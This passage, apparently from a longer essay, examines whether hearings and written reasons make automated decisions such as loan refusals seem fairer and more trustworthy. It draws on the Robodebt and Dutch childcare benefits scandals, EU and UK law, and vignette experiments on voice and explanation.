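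The EU's Digital Services Act sets out how people can challenge a decision in more detail than the GDPR does, but it covers online platforms rather than lenders. It would help the applicant if, for example, a marketplace closed her seller's account. The platform would have to give her reasons and allow her at least six months to complain for free. It could not leave the complaint to software alone, and it would have to reverse the decision if her complaint gave sufficient grounds. If she was still dissatisfied, she could take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision would not bind the platform. These rules have applied in full since February 2024, with exemptions for small platforms.

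The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened it. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets organisations make most kinds of significant decision by software alone, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. A lender that decides this way must tell the applicant about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if no person had a "meaningful" part in it, so a lender can't escape these duties by having an employee approve every score without reading it.

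A lender can follow all these rules and still talk very little with the applicant. It could send her an explanation, receive her objection through a form, have an employee look at the file, and write back that the decision stands. Experiments on appeals could test whether that would raise her trust.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government used software to claim back welfare payments from people whose reported earnings did not match their tax records. Welfare recipients reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office held totals for longer periods, often a whole year. The software divided each total evenly across the fortnights and treated any difference from what the person had reported as a sign of overpayment.

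Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits only in the other six, when she earned nothing. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$500 for each of the 26 fortnights. She had reported no income for the 13 fortnights in which she claimed, so the software would count A$6,500 as concealed income.

She could correct this, but only by proving that she had not earned the money. Department staff had previously checked such mismatches themselves, for example by asking employers for records. Under Robodebt, the department sent her a letter directing her to a website to confirm or correct the figures. If she did not reply, or could not find payslips from several years earlier, the averaged figure stood. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported in 2017 that the early letters omitted the telephone number of the team handling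 the reviews and did not make clear that the department would average her income if she supplied no other figures. Because nobody had told her about this method, she could not ask useful questions about it.

The royal commission that investigated the scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government's expected savings depended on keeping staff involvement low, and staff often referred people who reached them back to the website. Staff also had trouble being heard. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department in early 2017 to explain what was going wrong, but the scheme continued.

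People who appealed could win. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled that an averaged figure alone could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed against his ruling nor applied it to other cases, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not cite it. The government continued to rely on averaging alone until November 2019, when it conceded Deanna Amato's Federal Court case. By then it had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people without a legal basis, according to the judge who approved their class action settlement in 2021.

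The evidence about people's trust after the scheme is mostly testimony. People told the royal commission that they had become afraid of dealing with the welfare agency or had lost faith in government. Their testimony is good evidence that the scheme destroyed some people's trust, but the commission did not measure how many people felt this way or how much they had trusted the agency before.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

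The Dutch tax office pays parents an advance towards childcare costs and checks later whether they were entitled to it. For years it reclaimed a full year's benefit from parents who had made small mistakes, such as failing to prove they had paid their share of the bill. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee investigated and published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020.

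Software had a smaller role than in Robodebt. A risk model scored applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had unlawfully taken into account whether applicants were Dutch nationals. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials received no information about why the model had selected an application, so even a parent who reached the right official could not have learned the reason. But officials made the decisions, and some of the harshest treatment came from teams that investigated whole groups of parents because they suspected a childminding agency of fraud.

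The parents could contact the tax office, but they got little from it. In 2017, the Dutch National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 families and found that the office had asked for evidence without telling parents what was missing, and had taken far too long to answer objections. Parents who later requested their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. Parents whose debts the office attributed to intent or gross negligence could not get an ordinary repayment plan, and many never learned what they were supposed to have done.

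Parents also went to court, where judges heard their arguments and mostly ruled against them. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court accepted the tax office's view that the law required repayment in full. The parliamentary committee criticised the judges as well as the officials and politicians. As in Australia, an insider had already identified the problem. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, wrote in March 2017 that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

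The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. National surveys recorded a large fall in trust in parliament and government over the next two years, but that period also included the pandemic and the longest cabinet formation in Dutch history. The surveys can't show how much of the fall came from the affair, let alone from the way officials had treated parents who tried to explain themselves.

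### Whether missing dialogue explains the loss of trust

Both schemes took large sums from people who did not owe them, which is good reason to distrust an agency even if it listens well. The schemes therefore do not show by themselves that people lose trust when they cannot talk to whoever decides about them. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare the people in these schemes with people who faced wrong demands but got a proper hearing, and with people who faced correct demands but got no hearing.

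Official inquiries are unlikely to supply that comparison. Governments set them up after scandals, so they will rarely examine a scheme that is accurate and lawful but gives people no one to talk to, even if people trust it. Inquiries also hear mainly from the people a scheme harmed most, often after those people have learned that it was unlawful and come to see every earlier letter and phone call differently. Comparing Robodebt with the earlier checks doesn't isolate the effect of removing human contact, because the department also shifted the burden of proof and greatly increased the number of cases at about the same time.

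The Dutch affair counts against the simple claim that contact with a human being is enough for trust. Parents dealt with officials and judges, none of whom would depart from the rule that produced the debts. This fits the frustration effect, since the parents could see that their explanations made no difference. It also fits the simpler explanation that they were angry about the money.

The two schemes provide better evidence for the lawyers' first ground, that hearings catch mistakes. Carney identified the flaw in Robodebt about six months after the full online system began, but the government didn't act on it for more than another two and a half years. Citron argued that a hearing can be worth more than the single case, and this wider value was lost when a successful appeal cleared one person's debt but left the method in place for everyone else. An organisation can guard against this by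 recording why each challenge succeeded. If the same reason keeps recurring, the rule is probably at fault, and people who never complained are likely to have received wrong decisions too.

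## Offering a hearing before the machine decides

The GDPR lets a lender refuse an applicant first and hear her afterwards. A lender could also hear her before it decides, and have her speak to the software because staff time is expensive. Researchers had reasons to expect either that people would value such a hearing or that they would think it pointless.

### Two expectations about a machine that listens

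*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) describes, and then tests, the view that a chance to speak has no value unless someone understands what is said. On this view, a judge can understand a defendant's story, sympathise with it and show respect by listening, while software that turns speech into text and calculates a risk does none of this. Under group-value theory, too, people have little reason to value being heard by software.

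The opposite expectation, that people may feel heard by a machine, comes from work by the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues. They argued in the 1990s that people treat computers as social actors. In their experiments, people applied social rules to computers while knowing that the rules made no sense there. For example, they rated a computer more kindly when that same computer asked for the rating, and they responded well to one that flattered them.

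A hearing could also help simply by giving the software relevant facts. An applicant whose pay is about to rise benefits if the software takes that into account, whether or not it understands her. So even if people value a hearing before a machine, they are not necessarily treating the machine as a social partner.

### John Smith's three cases

Chen and colleagues ran two vignette experiments in the United States. In September 2020, 1,710 people each read one story about a man called John Smith, who lost in every version. In the refund case, he did not get his money back for a $2,500 camera that he said had a smudged lens. In the bail case, he stayed in jail before his trial because police found four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the sentencing case, he got the maximum of fifteen years for manslaughter after a bank teller had a fatal heart attack while he was robbing her.

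The researchers varied three things at random:

- Either a human or an algorithm decided. The text described both as highly competent.
- The decision was either interpretable, meaning that anyone could follow a flowchart to see how much each factor counted, or too complex to describe in simple terms.
- John either got a hearing or did not. If an algorithm was deciding, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the text added that this let the algorithm evaluate his credibility and emotions.

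Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. Having an algorithm decide lowered the average by 0.466 points. A hearing raised it by 0.297 and an interpretable decision by 0.305. These effects were similar in all three cases, even the one that involved judging how much a man was to blame.

The kind of case mattered more than any of the three features. Participants rated the refund procedure about a point lower than the other two, whoever decided. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may see private arbitration as less fair than a public court. If so, people may start out seeing a company that offers hearings as less fair than a judge.

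The first experiment did not refute the sceptical view. A hearing added 0.47 points when a human decided but only about 0.13 when an algorithm did. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.080) and could have been chance, so the researchers ran a larger experiment.

### The human-AI fairness gap

The second experiment, in March 2021, had 5,086 participants and used only the bail case. The researchers had calculated that about 5,000 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one in the first experiment.

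This time, having an algorithm decide lowered perceived fairness by 0.578 points. Chen and colleagues call this the human-AI fairness gap, the difference in fairness ratings between a human and an automated decision-maker in otherwise identical cases. A hearing raised ratings by 0.287 points and an interpretable decision by 0.295. The table gives the average ratings with and without a hearing, calculated from the researchers' reported coefficients.

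| Who decided on bail | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

The hearing added 0.355 points for the judge and 0.226 for the algorithm, and the gap between those two gains could easily be chance. Participants did not treat a hearing before an algorithm as meaningless, so the strong form of the sceptical view is wrong.

A hearing before software seems to help, but probably somewhat less than one before a person. The margin of error allows a machine's hearing to be worth anything from a third of a point less than a human's to slightly more. In both experiments, the estimated benefit was smaller for the machine. Pooling them, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a shortfall of about 0.17 points, which is borderline statistically significant.

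The study's design could have made the effect of a hearing look larger or smaller than it was. Every participant read that such cases only sometimes have a hearing, so those in the group without one knew that John had missed something other people get. They may have objected to this inconsistency as much as to the lack of a hearing. About a fifth of participants later misremembered whether John had had a hearing, which would make the effect look smaller. Participants were also all in the United States and read about someone else's case rather than facing a decision themselves.

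The experiments measured perceived fairness, not trust in the decision-maker. The researchers asked about trust in legal authorities only before participants read the story, so the answers can't show how a hearing affects that trust.

### Offsetting the gap

The average effects in the second experiment allow a simple sum:

−0.578 + 0.287 + 0.295 = 0.004

A machine that offers both a hearing and an interpretable decision is therefore rated about the same as a human who offers neither. Chen and colleagues also compared the two directly and found no significant difference. They call this effect algorithmic offsetting.

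The comparison is between a machine that offers a hearing and an interpretable decision and a human who offers neither. If the human offers both too, her rating rises by at least as much as the machine's did, and the gap returns to roughly its original size. The table shows this for hearings alone, with a gap of 0.52 points when neither offers one and 0.65 when both do.

Whether a hearing and a clear explanation can offset the fairness lost to automation depends on what the machine replaces. A lender whose staff used to decide from paper files, without meeting applicants or explaining anything, could automate the decision, add both features and lose little perceived fairness. A benefits office that already interviews claimants and explains its decisions clearly has neither feature left to add, so it should expect its fairness ratings to fall if it automates. Chen and colleagues argue that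 machine hearings may be cheap enough to offer in cases where no human ever gave one.

John always lost, so these experiments can't show whether the gap matters to people who win. *AI Decision Making with Dignity?* (Bankins, Formosa and colleagues, 2022) varied the outcome as well as the decision-maker. Its 446 participants imagined being employees whom a manager or an algorithm had assessed for decisions such as training, promotion or dismissal. None of the scenarios included a hearing. People generally felt that a human had treated them with more respect, but on some measures they preferred a favourable decision by the AI to an unfavourable one by a human. An organisation that asks only successful applicants about its software may not notice the gap.

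### Why participants rated the machine lower

To investigate what lay behind the gap, Chen and colleagues also asked participants whether they thought John felt he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments, and whether the decision-maker understood his perspective and considered all the relevant facts. Participants also estimated how often the decision-maker decided correctly.

The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect a particular belief accounts for. If people rate an algorithm as less fair only because they think it makes more mistakes, then people who think a judge and an algorithm are equally accurate should rate them as equally fair.

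Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3%, understanding for 12.0%, and voice for 2.0%. Participants seem to have rated the algorithm lower mainly because they expected it to make mistakes and miss facts, even though they had read that its predictions were very accurate.

The 2.0% figure concerns why machines rate lower than humans. The researchers gave John a hearing equally often before machine and human decisions, so hearings cannot explain that difference, though they may matter a great deal to both ratings. The evidence on whether hearings matter is the 0.287-point rise, which comes from comparing people whom the researchers assigned at random.

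The percentages are also less certain than that rise, because the researchers could assign the decision-maker at random but not the beliefs. They had to assume that no factor they had left out influenced both a participant's beliefs and her fairness rating. They adjusted for trust in legal authorities because it plausibly influences both. They also had to assume that replacing the judge with an algorithm changes the weight of each belief by the same amount for everyone. They acknowledge that the first assumption is strong and that no data can confirm it.

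Participants also rated fairness before they gave their views on accuracy and the rest, so some who disliked the algorithm may have chosen a low accuracy figure to match their fairness rating. The question about voice asked how John felt, while the others asked what participants themselves believed, so the share for voice is harder to compare with the others.

### Fair procedure and trust at work

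Experiments about workplaces have come closer to measuring trust, except for the earliest. *The importance of procedural justice in human-machine interactions* (Ötting and Maier, 2018) instead tested whether a fair procedure matters less when a machine follows it. Its two vignette experiments had 149 and 145 participants. In them, a human team leader, a humanoid robot or a computer allocated either new tasks or places on training courses, using a fair procedure in some versions and an unfair one in others.

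In Ötting and Maier's experiments, fairness affected people's attitudes and behaviour, including job satisfaction, about equally with the team leader, the robot and the computer. They had predicted that it would matter most with the team leader, less with the robot and least with the computer. However, each experiment had six groups of about 25 people, whereas Chen and colleagues needed 5,000 people for a reasonable chance of detecting a modest difference. The results make it unlikely that a fair procedure stops mattering when a computer follows it, but the experiments could have missed a moderate weakening of its effect. They also did not separate the effect of voice from that of other parts of a fair procedure.

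A later pair of experiments, the first with 229 participants, did find a difference between human and AI decision-makers. *Artificial intelligence as colleague and supervisor* (Ötting, 2021) examined how a fair procedure improves attitudes. The procedure worked mainly through trust for both kinds of decision-maker, but trust accounted for less of the effect when an AI decided.

She traced this to how much responsibility people attribute to the decision-maker. Employees can learn something about a manager's intentions from her choice to follow a fair procedure, but software makes no such choice. Fair treatment by software may therefore improve how people feel about a decision but earn less trust than the same treatment from a person.

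Two more recent studies tested voice itself. In *Let the user have a say*, Hellwig, Buchholz and colleagues (2023) had 138 people experience an automated decision firsthand. Participants monitored temperature scales on a screen, and a system then decided how many scales each person had to watch in the final round. Some participants could first tell the system how many they wanted.

People who had a say judged the system fairer, and people who judged it fairer trusted it more. This fits fairness heuristic theory, but the researchers varied whether people had a say and did not vary fairness, so the link between fairness and trust is only a correlation. The stakes were also low, since the worst outcome was having to watch a few more scales.

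Hellwig, Schmid-Palzer and Maier ran two vignette experiments with 108 people each, according to Universität Bielefeld's *Artikel zur Bedeutsamkeit von Voice im Kontext automatisierter Entscheidungen erschienen* (2025). In the vignettes, a human or a computer made a decision about the participant's work and either did or did not let the participant express a view. Being able to express a view raised trust, as well as satisfaction with the process and the job, for both kinds of decision-maker. This is the most direct evidence that a hearing before an automated decision can raise trust, although each group had only about 27 people, who were imagining the situation.

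They attributed the effect of voice to a feeling of control. That makes sense, because people cannot get much standing or respect from a machine. It also suggests that trust gained this way is fragile, because people who learn that their words could not have changed anything lose that feeling of control.

### What the hearing can cover

An organisation planning a hearing must first decide what people can usefully say in it. The table lists four things the loan applicant might say before the lender scores her, and what would have to happen for each to count.

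| What the applicant says | What would make it count |
|---|---|
| The lender has the wrong figure for her income. | The lender checks and corrects the figure before it runs the score. |
| Her pay goes up next month. | The system has a way to take future income into account, or a person adjusts the result. |
| Her brother will help with the payments but won't sign as co-applicant. | A person with authority to depart from the score weighs it. |
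| The lender should not use gender as a factor. | Whoever is responsible for the scoring rule considers changing it. |

Letting people correct figures is the cheapest kind of hearing to offer and the easiest to automate. The Robodebt website did little more than this, and people could not use it to dispute the averaging, which was the real fault. A lender can check for the same problem by reading a sample of what people say and counting the points its system cannot use. If many people raise the same one, the system probably lacks a variable it needs.

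The lender should also tell applicants in advance what the hearing covers. If it is only for checking facts, applicants who know this can take objections to the rule elsewhere. Someone who describes her whole situation on a form will feel cheated if she finds out that the system uses only the numbers.

Some people will want to speak to a person no matter what information the software can accept. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose repeatedly between two hiring systems. They were 13 percentage points more likely to choose a system if it gave them the option of a human evaluation from the start, and 27 points more likely if a human made the final decision. The second effect was about as large as that of cutting wrongful rejections from 30% of qualified applicants to 10%.

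People did not value the human option more when the system made more errors, which suggests that they do not want it only as a way to avoid mistakes. Wang and colleagues measured which system people would choose, but a person may choose the better of two systems without trusting either.

### How the system uses what people say

The lender can extract facts from an applicant's statement, such as the date and size of a pay rise, and include them when it runs the score. It can also score the statement itself or pass it to a member of staff. Software or staff can mishear or misread facts when extracting them, so the applicant should see the extracted facts and be able to correct them before the lender decides.

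Scoring the statement is closer to John Smith's case, in which an algorithm supposedly judged his credibility and emotions from the hearing. That claim may have made the hearing look more valuable than a real one would be. A system that judges people this way could favor confident, fluent speakers over people with the same facts but a weaker command of the language. A lender can check for this by submitting the same facts in several wordings, or in several accents if people speak aloud, and seeing whether the result changes. Language models can now also ask follow-up questions, but the lender still has to decide how the answers affect the score.

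Whichever method it uses, the lender should test whether hearings affect decisions at all. It can rerun a sample of past cases without the statements and count how many results change. If almost none do, either people said nothing relevant or the system ignored what they said. The lender can find out which by submitting test applications, each with a statement containing a fact that ought to change the result. If the system fails this test, the hearing is a sham, and Chen and colleagues warn that organisations could use long hearings of this kind to make an unfair procedure look fair.

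People also need some sign that their words were received. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) concerns group votes, not decisions about one person, but its interviews illustrate the point. Participants who could neither express their views nor see how the group had voted described the process as hollow and had the lowest trust of any group. Because they lacked both, the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. A participant in another group suspected that the vote percentages weren't real until they heard their own voice played back, which convinced them that the profiles on display belonged to actual participants.

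A lender could do something similar by sending a short record with its decision, showing what it understood the applicant to have said and what effect that had. The record might show that the lender counted her pay rise but her score was still too low. This would let her spot a misunderstanding, but it would also make clear when her statement had changed nothing, the situation that can produce the frustration effect. Explaining why a point did not count might reduce the frustration, though none of these experiments tested that.

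## Giving reasons for the decision

A lender can also give an applicant written reasons for a refusal without letting her reply. Software can add these reasons to every refusal at almost no cost, which makes them the main alternative to dialogue. If applicants trusted a decision as much after a good letter as after a conversation, few lenders would pay for the conversation.

### Four kinds of reason

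The table gives an example of each kind for the loan case. The figures come from the case, but the sentences are invented.

| Kind of reason | What the lender could write |
|---|---|
| Bare reference to the rules | "We decided on your application under our lending rules." |
| Abstract rule | "We lend when an applicant's income, credit history and loan terms make repayment likely." |
| Causal reason | "We refused because you have no co-applicant and asked for a term of 480 months." |
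| Counterfactual | "Had you asked for a term of 408 months or less, we would have approved the loan." |

Saying only that the decision followed the rules gives the applicant an empty reason, because she could have assumed that. If the lender states the abstract rule, she learns what it looks for but has to work out for herself where she fell short. Causal reasons and counterfactuals are both individualised, meaning that they apply the rule to the facts of her case.

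Counterfactuals have a practical advantage for lenders that use machine learning. These systems learn correlations from past cases, so a lender may be unable to establish what caused a score, but it can change one input, run the system again and see whether the result changes. However, several counterfactuals can be true at once, and the lender chooses which the applicant sees. It could pick one she can act on, such as the shorter term, or one that is no use to her, such as buying in the countryside when she wants to live in the city.

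### Refusals by German authorities

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, compared these four kinds of reason with no reason at all. They recruited 4,250 people in Germany, matched to the population by age, gender and education. Each participant read three letters in which a public authority turned someone down:

- An Afghan asylum seeker in Cologne wanted to move to a reception centre in Hamburg, where his sister lived.
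- A mother wanted a place for her daughter in a bilingual daycare centre within walking distance.
- A graduate in business psychology wanted to take a master's degree in psychology.

The three letters each participant received all gave the same kind of reason. They were either signed by an official called Meyer or came with a note that the decision was fully automated. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. They did not measure trust in the decision-maker.

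The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the average compared with a letter that gave no reasons, and how large a gap remained between human and automated decisions.

| Reason in the letter | Rise, human decision | Rise, automated decision | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.58 |
| Bare reference to the rules | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Abstract rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
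| Causal reason | 0.82 | 1.22 | 0.19 |
| Counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |

Causal reasons raised ratings by 1.219 points for automated decisions and by 0.822 for human ones, so the gap between them fell from 0.577 points to about 0.19. An automated decision with a causal reason also scored about 0.64 points higher than an official's decision without one. But the highest-rated letters averaged only about 4, the middle of the scale.

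These effects are large compared with those of a hearing. In Chen and colleagues' bail experiment, a hearing before an algorithm added 0.226 points on a scale of the same length. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments involved different countries and cases, and a refusal with no explanation is a very low baseline. Chen and colleagues found that interpretable decisions added only about 0.3 points, but their participants never saw the reasoning.

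Reasons may help automated decisions more because people assume that an official had some reason for refusing, even if she didn't state it, but don't assume this about software. This explanation is a conjecture, though Henning and Langenbach did check that the difference was not an artefact of ratings bunching at the top of the scale. If it is right, the law in some places waives the duty to give reasons where reasons seem to help most. German administrative law, for example, has an exception to this duty for automated decisions.

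### When the reason does not fit the case

The results varied between the three letters, and their wording may explain why. In the university case, the abstract rule set a grade limit of 2.10 and also required a relevant degree. The applicant's 1.90 was within the limit, since 1.0 is the top grade in Germany. Participants therefore saw that she met the only requirement they could check but was still rejected. When an official had signed this letter, they rated it as less fair than one that only cited the rules.

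Henning and Langenbach suggest that the ratings in this case may have been low because the rule was much longer than in the other two. Their experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the apparent contradiction. The individualised letters cleared up the contradiction by mentioning that she had too few credits in physiological and biological psychology. With these letters, the gap between human and automated decisions almost vanished.

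In the daycare case, people preferred the causal explanation, which was that the three centres the mother had chosen were full. The counterfactual explanation was that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away. She had asked for a centre within walking distance, so this amounted to advice to change her preference.

The asylum seeker's counterfactual was that he could have moved if his wife or child, rather than his sister, had been living in Hamburg. He couldn't change that, yet participants rated this explanation at least as highly as the causal reason. A counterfactual can apparently make a refusal seem fairer by showing what would have qualified, even when the person can't meet that condition.

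### Why an empty reason works

The bare reference to the rules raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points, even though participants learned nothing about the case from it. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that explanations work by informing people.

One possible explanation is habit. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, people were more willing to let a stranger go ahead of them at a photocopier if the stranger gave a reason, even one as empty as having to make copies. But the empty reason worked only when the favour was small. If people accept empty reasons because they aren't paying attention, someone who has just lost a daycare place should be harder to satisfy than a study participant reading about the loss.

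Another explanation is that the sentence gives people some information. An authority that cites its rules is at least claiming that it did not act on a whim, and consistency is one of Leventhal's six rules for a fair procedure.

Explanations may also build trust by showing effort. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) found that explanations in any form strengthened trust and the behaviour that depends on it. They suggest that people may simply like to see a government trying to explain. Their systems made recommendations to citizens rather than decisions about them, so less was at stake. Customers who get no acceptable reason for a decision tend to suspect disrespect or prejudice, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them*.

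A rise in fairness ratings does not show that people understood the decision. An authority could add one stock sentence to its rejection letters and get better ratings, even if applicants still didn't know why they were rejected. It can check for this by asking a sample of rejected applicants why they were turned down and comparing their answers with the reasons recorded in their files.

The result also affects how to read other experiments, because part of the benefit of any explanation may come from being given a reason at all, rather than from its content. An empty reason is therefore a better baseline than no reason. Against that baseline, a causal reason added about 0.92 points for automated decisions, compared with 1.22 against no reason, and about 0.43 points for human decisions.

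In *Common sense or censorship*, Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021) showed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal a profane or hateful social media post that a moderator had removed. The moderator was either a man or an algorithm called ModerHate. The baseline group read only that the post broke the platform's rules, another group also got a link to those rules, and a third learned whether the problem was profanity or hate speech.

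The specific reason made moderation seem more transparent, but it did not make an algorithmic moderator seem fairer or more trustworthy than the bare reference did. This is weaker evidence against explanations than it seems, because participants had just read the offending post and could see what was wrong with it. They were also bystanders, whereas someone whose own post is removed may not think it was hateful.

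When an algorithm had removed a profane post, adding the link to the rules lowered trust by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale and the perceived fairness of the outcome by 0.28. People sent to a page of rules have to work out which one applies, and they may conclude that none does. Many organisations explain refusals with a link because it is the easiest explanation to automate.

### Reasons and trust

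Experiments on loans have measured trust more often. In *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) ran a larger version of the 2021 pilot study, with 397 participants and an added group that got no explanation. The ratings below are averages on five-point scales.

| What participants saw | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal only | 2.71 | 3.01 |
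| The factors and the applicant's details | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| The same, with the factors ranked | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| The same, with three counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 |

In the larger study, trust again tended to rise as the explanation grew, but counterfactuals added only 0.08 points of trust, compared with 0.44 in the pilot, and the smaller gain could easily be chance. Counterfactuals did make people feel better informed, so a lender that measured only informational fairness would have inferred a gain in trust that may not exist.

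The bare list of factors had little effect on either rating. However, participants who saw only the refusal did not learn that software had made the decision, while everyone else did, so a dislike of automation may have cancelled out any benefit of the list.

Demirdag (2022), in *Consumer Responses to Algorithmic Decisions*, avoided this problem by telling all 901 participants who or what had refused them a loan. Trust averaged 2.97 out of 7 when the bank said nothing about how it had decided, and 3.60 when it named the factors it had considered, such as the applicant's debts and record of paying bills. Naming these factors raised trust more when an algorithm had decided than when a bank agent had.

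Participants who saw the list also felt they understood the decision much better, although the bank had not told them how it weighed the factors or which one had counted against them. Some of that understanding was an illusion, which a lender could exploit.

A second experiment by Demirdag, with 1,203 participants, is more reassuring. Some participants read that the bank used a blind procedure, and others read that its procedure could be biased. Naming the factors raised trust in the blind procedure, where they were ordinary financial ones, but lowered trust in the potentially biased procedure, where they were gender, race, age and religion. Real reasons can therefore make trust better warranted, because people use them to judge the rule. A bank with a discriminatory rule would do better to give an empty reason, so a regulator should not accept one.

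Giving reasons only works if the reasons are true, and the people who read them can rarely tell. A lender or auditor can test a counterfactual reason, such as "you would have been approved with a higher income", by making the stated change in a sample of past applications and running the system again. If the result is still a refusal, the applicant was given false advice as well as a false reason.

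In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) compared giving people access to an algorithm used in public decisions with explaining its decision to them. The study used two scenarios, a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have a lot. Explanation raised the perceived trustworthiness of the decision more than access did, and it somewhat raised that of the human decision-maker too. But the effects differed between the scenarios, so an agency can't assume that an explanation that worked for visas will work for fraud.

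Fang and colleagues repeated the study in 2025. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed. Explanations again raised trust, but access to the algorithm mattered too. The case for explaining decisions is therefore stronger than it was in 2023, but there is less reason to offer explanations instead of opening the system to inspection.

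### Style and length

Researchers had earlier doubted whether the type of explanation mattered much. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested four types on cases that included refused loans and promotions. They told people how much each fact had counted, what would have changed the result, what had happened to a similar past customer, or how people of the same age, gender or income generally fared.

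In one online study, 325 people each saw decisions explained in one of these styles or not explained at all. The style made little difference to how just they thought the decisions were. But in another study, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same person, and they thought decisions explained by a similar customer's record were less fair than decisions explained by a counterfactual. In interviews, people had objected to judging someone by what somebody else had done. Binns and colleagues concluded that there may be no best style.

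Henning and Langenbach's results mostly fit this. They too found no overall difference between causal reasons and counterfactuals, and they had a much better chance of finding one, with about 420 people in each group compared with 65 in the other study. The results depended instead on whether the letter dealt with the applicant's own case. They cite an experiment by Warren and colleagues, on legal limits for driving, in which counterfactuals led to more trust than causal reasons. Still, a lender that already gives one kind of individualised reason probably has little to gain by switching to the other.

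Binns and colleagues measured perceived justice, not trust. They also dropped a standard question about whether people had been able to express their views, because it was hard to interpret when a computer had made the decision. Their online results therefore can't show whether a good explanation makes up for not being heard, although one interviewee complained that there was "no sense of negotiation".

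René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) is the usual source for the claim that people can be told too much. Henning and Langenbach cite it for the finding that explanations reduce trust in automated decisions when they are too numerous, long or complicated. Schoeffer and colleagues cite it for the finding that too little transparency can also have undesirable effects.

The larger loan study gives this partial support. Trust did not fall as explanations got longer, though it levelled off with the longest ones. But among people who felt equally well informed, those who had received more information trusted the system slightly less. Extra text seems to increase trust only when it makes readers feel better informed, and otherwise it may slightly reduce trust. A lender could start with the one or two facts that decided the case and make the rest available to applicants who want it.

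### Explanation as part of a conversation

The sociologist Elena Esposito questions the contrast between explaining and talking. In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (2022) and a companion paper, she treats explaining as communication fitted to the listener, rather than as handing over information. A loan officer who explains a refusal tells the applicant something that makes sense to him, not what happened in her brain, and tries again if he looks puzzled. On this view, a good explanation is already part of a dialogue, and publishing how the software works is no substitute for one.

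A good explanation doesn't always need that kind of adjustment. Henning and Langenbach's letters were fixed texts that nobody could reply to, yet the individualised ones removed about two thirds of the fairness gap, so people evidently don't need a conversation to find an automated decision much fairer.

Esposito could answer that these letters worked because someone had anticipated what the reader would ask. Almost everyone who is refused wants to know what went wrong in their own case, and the individualised letters explained this. The university's abstract rule failed because it didn't explain why an applicant with a good enough grade was still refused. This claim is weaker than the original, but the evidence supports it better. However, if any letter that anticipates a question counts as dialogue, the word no longer distinguishes applicants who can ask something from those who can't.

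A fixed text can achieve more when people's questions are predictable. Schoeffer and colleagues asked participants what information was missing. Of those who saw only the refusal, 79% wanted more, mostly the reason for it. The share fell to 37% among those who also saw ranked factors, and to 22% among those who saw both ranked factors and counterfactuals. These figures may be too low, since the researchers counted anyone who left the question blank as satisfied.

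The questions also changed. People who had seen the factors wanted to know why the lender used those and not others, such as what the money was for. One participant who thought it unfair to consider gender at all wanted to know how much it had counted. Each answer let people ask more specific questions, although fewer people asked any. Some people felt better informed than others after reading the same text, especially those who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI.

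A fixed explanation thus seems to satisfy most readers in a simple case and to leave a minority with questions that are harder to foresee. That minority is probably larger when the decision involves discretion. Henning and Langenbach used decisions with clear criteria and leave open how well giving reasons would work in more contested ones. Their experiment also had no group that could ask questions, so it can't show how much a conversation would add to a good letter.

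A lender can find out what its decision letter leaves unclear by recording the questions people ask after reading it. If many people ask the same question, the answer belongs in the next version of the letter. The lender needs a person or a chatbot to answer the other questions.

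## Letting people contest the decision

An applicant who has read a clear refusal letter may still think the lender got it wrong. She can then appeal, and the GDPR gives her the right to do so if the refusal was fully automated. Unlike the letter, an appeal can change the result, but it comes after the refusal, when she may already have decided what she thinks of the lender.

### From refusal to correction

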